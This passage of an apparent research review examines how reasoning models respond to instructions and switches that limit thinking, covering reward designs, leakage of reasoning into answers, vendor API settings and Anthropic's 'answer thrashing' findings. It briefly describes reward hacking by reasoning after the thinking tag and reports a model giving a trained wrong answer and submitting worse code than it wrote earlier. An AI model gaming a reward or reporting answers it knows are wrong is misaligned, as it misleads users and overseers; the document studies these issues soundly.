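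*L1* (2025), by Aggarwal and Welleck, does make the reward depend on it. Each training prompt asks for a certain number of tokens, and the reward for one version of the model is

$$R = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}] - \alpha\,\lvert n_{\text{requested}} - n \rvert,$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens the model writes and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Another version treats the requested number as a maximum. With the figures for QwQ-32B above, a request for 35 tokens would make a direct answer worthwhile if $\alpha$ were greater than about 0.00011. The same $\alpha$ wouldn't discourage a long trace if the prompt had asked for one. L1 therefore has no single token saving, because the saving depends on the user's request.

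Fu and colleagues included both versions of L1 in MathIF, along with DeepScaleR-1.5B, the model that Aggarwal and Welleck started from. Each version of L1 met every constraint on 19.8% of the prompts, compared with 14.5% for DeepScaleR. Without constraints, the L1 models solved 53.8% and 55.5% of the problems, slightly fewer than DeepScaleR's 58.1%. With constraints, they solved 42.9% and 45.7%, while DeepScaleR solved 36.2%. Training a model to obey requests about length may have helped it follow other instructions, but shorter reasoning could also explain the improvement.

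A developer can also train a model to obey a switch that turns thinking on or off, as Qwen did with Qwen3's hard switch. According to *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026), Qwen fine-tuned the largest Qwen3 models on a mixture of examples with and without thinking, and the smaller models learned both modes from the larger ones.

A model may still reason in its response when its thinking phase is empty. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (2026), which deals with reward hacking in models that choose between thinking and non-thinking modes, defines non-thinking as an output with nothing in the thinking phase. If a reward used only that definition, a model could earn the reward by writing the same reasoning after the closing thinking tag.

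Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, tested six recent models for visible reasoning on yes-or-no, multiple-choice and open-ended questions. GPT-5.5 judged whether the text before each answer contained a step of inference. With its thinking mode disabled, DeepSeek-V4-Flash still reasoned visibly in 99.9% of its responses to open-ended questions. Visible reasoning was least common on yes-or-no questions. The models were also more likely to give only an answer when the researchers rewrote the same questions to list possible answers, so question difficulty can't explain the whole pattern.

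Disabling a model's thinking mode doesn't tell it to write only the answer, so reasoning in the response isn't necessarily disobedience. Lei and colleagues therefore also gave the models strict instructions to write only the answer. On open-ended questions, the share of responses containing only an answer rose from almost zero to about 40% on average across the five models whose thinking they could disable fully. Accuracy fell by about 15 points. If the responses that complied account for the whole drop, the models lost about 0.15/0.40, or 0.38, correct answers for each additional response that complied. The true loss is probably smaller, because some of the other responses may also have become shorter and less accurate. Still, the result suggests that the conflict between correctness and obedience in QwQ-32B also exists in 2026 models.

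Training can improve compliance, but some loss of accuracy may be unavoidable. Kwon and colleagues' fine-tuning on instructions about the trace also raised compliance and lowered accuracy. If a model needs written working to solve a problem, no reward can make it give only a number when asked and keep its full accuracy, so the developer has to decide whether compliance or accuracy matters more.

### Habits copied from traces

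The rival view is that models reason at length because they have learned to imitate long traces. DeepSeek's distilled models reason at length even though DeepSeek never rewarded them for correct answers, so imitation is enough to produce the behaviour. Fu and colleagues' results with Qwen2.5-7B suggest that imitation can also reduce how well a model follows instructions more than reinforcement learning does.

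Some of the other evidence for this view is weaker than it looks. In Li and colleagues' tests, the 7-billion-parameter distilled model scored 30.9% on IF-Eval, compared with 63.6% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. But DeepSeek built the distilled model from a mathematics version of Qwen, not the instruction-trained one, so imitation may not have caused the whole gap. Fu and colleagues also found that adding constraints lowered the distilled models' accuracy much more than QwQ-32B's, and suggest that the limits of imitation may be responsible. However, s1-32B also learned only by imitation, and its accuracy fell only from 62.9% to 61.0%, about as little as QwQ-32B's.

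When thinking is pre-closed, the larger distilled models usually stop at the closing tag on easy problems, while QwQ-32B often starts thinking again. Both the incentive argument and imitation predict this difference. On the imitation account, distilled models stop at the tag because an answer always follows it in the traces they learn from. A reward for the final answer doesn't depend on where the reasoning appears, so an RL-trained model could earn the same reward by reasoning after the tag. Neither account easily explains why distilled models resume thinking on some hard problems, unless the lack of any working in the input matters more than the tag.

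The two causes can also work in sequence, because the distilled models copied traces that reinforcement learning had shaped. Separating the causes would require training one copy of a base model by imitation and another by reinforcement learning, then telling both to answer directly, with the thinking phase open and with it closed. Fu and colleagues have already trained four base models in both ways, but they tested only whether the models obeyed constraints such as word limits and bans on commas.

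## What is seen in deployed products

Most of these experiments used small, open models because the researchers had to train the models or alter their reasoning text. Public evidence about the large commercial models of late 2026 comes mainly from product documentation, users' reports and system cards (the reports that developers publish about new models). This evidence covers newer models than the experiments do, but product documentation is written to help customers use a product and seldom gives failure rates.

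### Which models users can switch off

Programmers control thinking through an API, the interface their software uses to send requests to a model. In its guide to reasoning models, OpenAI lists seven levels of reasoning effort, from "none" to "max", though each model accepts only some. Anthropic also has effort levels, plus a separate thinking setting with a "disabled" value. Anthropic's *Thinking* lists which Claude models accept that value.

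| Developer | Users can't turn thinking off | Users can turn thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.5 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5; Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2; Mythos Preview, 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and older Opus models; Opus 5 and Haiku 5.5 at high effort or below |

At high effort or below, users of Claude Sonnet 5.5 can turn off the thinking before a response, but the model still writes short progress updates between tool calls, such as web searches. It therefore fits neither column.

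If a user tries to disable thinking on a model in the middle column, the API returns an error. This error comes from a rule in the company's software and doesn't show that the model is unable to answer directly. Claude Opus 5.5 and the other Claude models in that column use what Anthropic calls adaptive thinking, which lets the model skip the thinking phase. Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking* describes responses without thinking as normal for simple requests.

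Performance may be one reason for removing the switch. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5*, thinking at low effort gives better results on most tasks than disabling thinking, at a similar cost. OpenAI has changed its policy more than once. Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type*, a reference page for programmers, states that models before GPT-5.1 didn't support "none" and that GPT-5.1 used it by default. The newest models in OpenAI's guide again don't support it. Whether a product has an off switch is therefore a poor guide to what the model could do.

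Google's Gemini 2.5 models take a thinking budget in tokens and its Gemini 3 models take named levels, according to the documentation of OpenClaw, a program that works with models from several companies. Nette's *Options and Reasoning Effort*, the manual for a programming library, describes turning off Gemini's thinking by setting the budget to zero. But in *reasoning_effort*, a bug report on Google's developer forum, a user wrote that Gemini 3 Flash Preview had rejected "minimal", although the documentation listed it. The error message listed "none" as a valid value.

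According to OpenClaw's documentation, MiniMax, a Chinese developer, says its M2 models accept the thinking setting "disabled" but ignore it and keep thinking. A programmer who didn't know this could easily think the model was disobeying an instruction.

The options for an open model also depend on which company hosts it. Tinfoil, a hosting company, says that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro always reason. *Reasoning effort*, from another host, Doubleword, lists "none" as a supported value for Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The two hosts may run Kimi differently, or Doubleword may accept "none" without turning reasoning off.

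### What the settings do

Developers present these controls as similar options, but they act in different ways.

| Setting | How it works | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Effort level on Claude | The software writes the level into the prompt | The model thinks more or less than the user wanted |
| Qwen3's hard switch | The template turns thinking off, and the model has had training in this mode | The model reasons in its answer |
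| Limit on output tokens | The software stops the model at the limit | The response ends before the answer |
| Hidden thinking text | The API leaves the text out of the response | The model thinks as usual, and the user pays for it |

The first row comes from Anthropic's *Steering thinking*. Like a suppression prompt, an effort level is part of the text that the model reads. The difference is presumably training, since a developer can teach a model what each level means, while a user's sentence may be unlike anything the model was trained on. Anthropic calls effort soft guidance and doesn't promise a particular number of tokens. In its documentation for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic says that the model follows effort levels strictly, especially the low ones, and that it may think too little on moderately complex tasks, which is the opposite of the problem Hu and colleagues describe.

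OpenAI says only that its effort setting guides the model on how much to think. The setting could work through a value in the prompt, a change to the template or a combination of methods. At every level, OpenAI's models use fewer tokens on simple tasks, so a level isn't a fixed token budget.

Of these controls, only a token limit guarantees a maximum, but it doesn't help the model finish. Unlike Qwen's thinking budget, an ordinary output limit simply ends the response. OpenAI warns that a model can use up the limit on reasoning before it writes any visible text, so the user pays without getting an answer. It recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output when first trying these models.

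### Instructions in current products

A reasoning switch lets programmers control cost without editing what their users write. That is useful even if the model obeys written requests, so building one doesn't show that prompts fail.

Anthropic also recommends written requests. *Steering thinking*, whose examples use Claude Opus 5, advises programmers to lower the effort level first, then add a prompt if the model still thinks too often. Anthropic says that adding "Answer directly without deliberating." to a user's message suppresses thinking for that turn, and suggests doing this for routine confirmations in a long task.

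This is a company's description of its own product, and it includes no figures. Anthropic also warns that the effect can depend on the exact wording and tells customers to compare results with and without the prompt. Still, the description is the clearest statement from a developer that a suppression prompt can work on a recent reasoning model. Such a prompt may work better on Claude than a similar one did on QwQ-32B in Liu and colleagues' tests, because adaptive thinking makes skipping the thinking phase a normal option.

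When users disable thinking on Claude Opus 5, the model occasionally writes thinking tags or other internal tags in its visible response. Anthropic reports that a system prompt rule against thinking or reasoning makes this more common, and it advises programmers to delete any such rule. It recommends a general instruction not to write internal tags instead, because instructions that mention thinking tags by name work less well.

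This gives some support to the idea that "don't think" makes thinking more prominent for a model. But the reports are about tags, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the model also reasons more. Naming a tag could make the model more likely to write it, just as naming any unusual word does. The reports don't contradict the advice to write "Answer directly without deliberating", which is for a model with thinking turned on, where it can prevent a thinking phase. With thinking disabled, a rule against thinking can only affect the answer, because there is no thinking phase to prevent.

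Asking a model for more checking can also waste tokens. Anthropic states in its guide that Claude Opus 5 verifies its work without being told to, and that prompts asking for a final check cause "over-verification". Removing those prompts saved tokens without lowering quality. So an instruction to check adds to the checking this model already does, even when the extra check is useless. Anthropic doesn't say there how much the model still checks without the instruction, or how much of that checking is useful.

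### What outsiders can measure

Customers can measure how much a commercial model thinks, because OpenAI and Anthropic both report the number of reasoning tokens for each request. Anyone could send the same thousand questions with and without a suppression prompt and publish the difference. The reasoning itself is much harder to examine. OpenAI's API doesn't show it. Anthropic offers a summary written by a different model, and no setting returns the original text. A summary could easily leave out repeated checks, or a correct answer that the model reached and then abandoned.

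Users also can't repeat the experiments with pre-closed thinking on some of these models. According to Anthropic's *migration guide*, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 return an error if a programmer writes the beginning of the model's reply. In conversations that use tools, the API also rejects thinking text that a user has altered. Cuesta-Ramirez and colleagues disguised a correct solution as the model's own work. Researchers couldn't do that with these models, but they could still put the solution in the user's message and state its source.

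Changes to the settings make comparisons over time harder. A request that doesn't mention thinking runs without it on Claude Opus 4.8 and with it on Claude Opus 5, so a program that switched to Opus 5 could produce far more tokens even if both models responded to instructions in the same way. The names of effort levels are also an unreliable basis for comparison. For benchmarks, Anthropic instead recommends matching models by how much they actually think. A developer could change what a level does without renaming it, and customers might notice only a change in their token counts.

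### Long answers with thinking turned off

The clearest sign of reasoning outside the thinking phase is a very long answer. Marie (2026) describes such answers from "Instruct" models in *Disable “Thinking,” Still Get Thousands of Tokens*, a March post in his newsletter The Kaitchup. Developers sell these models as a cheaper alternative to reasoning models, but on AIME problems several of them write thousands of tokens, including self-directed questions, hesitations and abandoned attempts.

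Qwen released Qwen3 4B Instruct 2507 as a separate model after its first Qwen3 models had combined thinking and non-thinking modes. Marie reports that it scored nearly 30 points higher on AIME than the first version did with thinking off. He argues that much of the progress in such models comes from longer output, and that benchmark scores mean little without token counts. To test this, he made AIME-Instruct, which keeps the AIME problems but adds a new prompt and rules meant to prevent thinking. He ran it with several token limits on recent instruct models, including Ministral 3 and OLMo 3, and on older ones such as Llama 3.1 8B. Many of the models relied on substantial unlabelled reasoning, though the amount varied widely.

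Marie calls the extra text hard to suppress and often useless to the user. But it may still help the model find the answer, as the higher AIME scores suggest. A long answer doesn't by itself show that the model disobeyed an instruction, because "Instruct" is a product label and choosing such a model isn't a request to leave out the working. Marie suggests capping the output to save money. For example, if a model usually succeeds within about 10,000 tokens, he would stop it at 15,000, assuming it probably won't succeed after that.

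*Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) concludes that hybrid models, which can run with thinking on or off, suppress reasoning only partially. It reports that on AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B averaged 11,394 tokens and 63% accuracy with thinking on, and 4,062 tokens and 24% accuracy with it off. Turning thinking off therefore removed 64% of the output, while Liu and colleagues' suppression prompt removed 20% for QwQ-32B on the same exam. The comparison is rough because the models differ.

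An average of 4,062 tokens is compatible with two different failures. The model might write a moderately long solution every time, or it might usually write a short one and sometimes fall back into full-length reasoning. Suppose that a short solution takes 1,000 tokens, an invented figure, and that a relapse takes as long as normal thinking. The share of relapses would then be

$$q = \frac{4{,}062 - 1{,}000}{11{,}394 - 1{,}000} \approx 29\%.$$

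In that case, the switch would work on about 70% of the problems. If every solution were moderately long, the switch would never fully work. The distribution of lengths would distinguish these cases, and it would be more useful than the average for predicting costs.

*Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* recommends training with more examples of direct answers and teaching the two modes in separate phases. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) accepts that such training can substantially reduce the leakage, but argues that it may not be enough. It attributes the mixing of the two behaviours to the feed-forward parameters that both modes share, the part of each layer that processes tokens one at a time. It therefore separates the modes in the model's architecture. On mathematics and science benchmarks with thinking off, the separated model wrote shorter answers, showed far less leakage and was more accurate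 than ordinary hybrid models.

Accuracy rose when the leaked reasoning was removed, which suggests that the model didn't need all of it to solve the problems and that at least some was a side effect of training one set of parameters for two jobs. But the change in architecture affects more than the leakage, so the gain could have another cause. *Path-Lock Expert* does not claim to have solved hybrid thinking in general.

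Both papers treat the leakage as a failure of the switch, which is fair because users turn thinking off to save time and money. But the leakage is weaker evidence about whether models follow instructions than Lei and colleagues' tests, which added a strict instruction to write only the answer.

### Answer thrashing in Claude Opus 4.6

System cards occasionally describe a model that works out one answer and gives another. In its February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports "answer thrashing", in which the model switches back and forth between two answers. Anthropic saw several cases during training, and had seen the same behaviour in Claude Opus 4.5.

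In the published example, the model must find the area of a triangle. It reaches the equation $-\tfrac{1}{2}S = -12$, which gives $S = 24$, but repeatedly writes 48. It points out the mistake ("I keep writing 48 by accident"), corrects it and makes it again many times. At the end, it derives 24 again but puts 48 in the final answer box. This is a right-to-wrong flip, although the model never gives a reason to doubt 24.

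Anthropic attributes this to an error in the answer key. The correct area is 24, but training had rewarded the model for answering 48. Anthropic often found thrashing on problems with wrong labels like this. If the reward is for matching the answer key, repeated training on the problem would make the model more and more likely to answer 48, even after its reasoning led to 24.

Measurements inside the model supported this account. Anthropic used an attribution graph, which links an output to the internal features that contributed to it, and traced the answer 48 to a feature labeled "say 48" that was already active while the model was reading the problem. A second tool, which describes a model's internal state in words, generated a description saying that 48 is the standard answer to this classic problem. These analyses cover a single transcript, so they don't show that every case has the same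 cause.

The Claude case resembles an experiment in *The First Impression Problem*, in which a model trained on wrong letter counts reasoned for longer and made more mistakes. In both, training taught the model an answer that careful working contradicted. The Claude case is more extreme, because the model gave the learned answer even though it had identified it as wrong. The model had a specific reason to hesitate on this problem, which a correct answer key would have removed, so the case doesn't support the idea of a general drive to keep thinking.

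Anthropic did not see thrashing episodes in ordinary pilot use and doesn't expect them to be common outside training. It gives no rate for them. It estimates that an internal feature associated with panic and anxiety was active in about 0.5% of reinforcement learning episodes, but this figure doesn't measure how often thrashing happened, because the feature was also active in many long traces that showed no sign of distress.

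The same card mentions a related problem in tests of AI research tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 kept revising working solutions and introduced bugs late in the process, so it submitted worse code than it had written earlier. Anthropic found this through a new analysis in which a Claude model compared the test results, but the card doesn't give the number of submissions affected. A programmer, unlike someone solving an AIME problem, can run the code before and after each change. A model that tests every revision and keeps the last working version could therefore continue revising without losing a correct solution.
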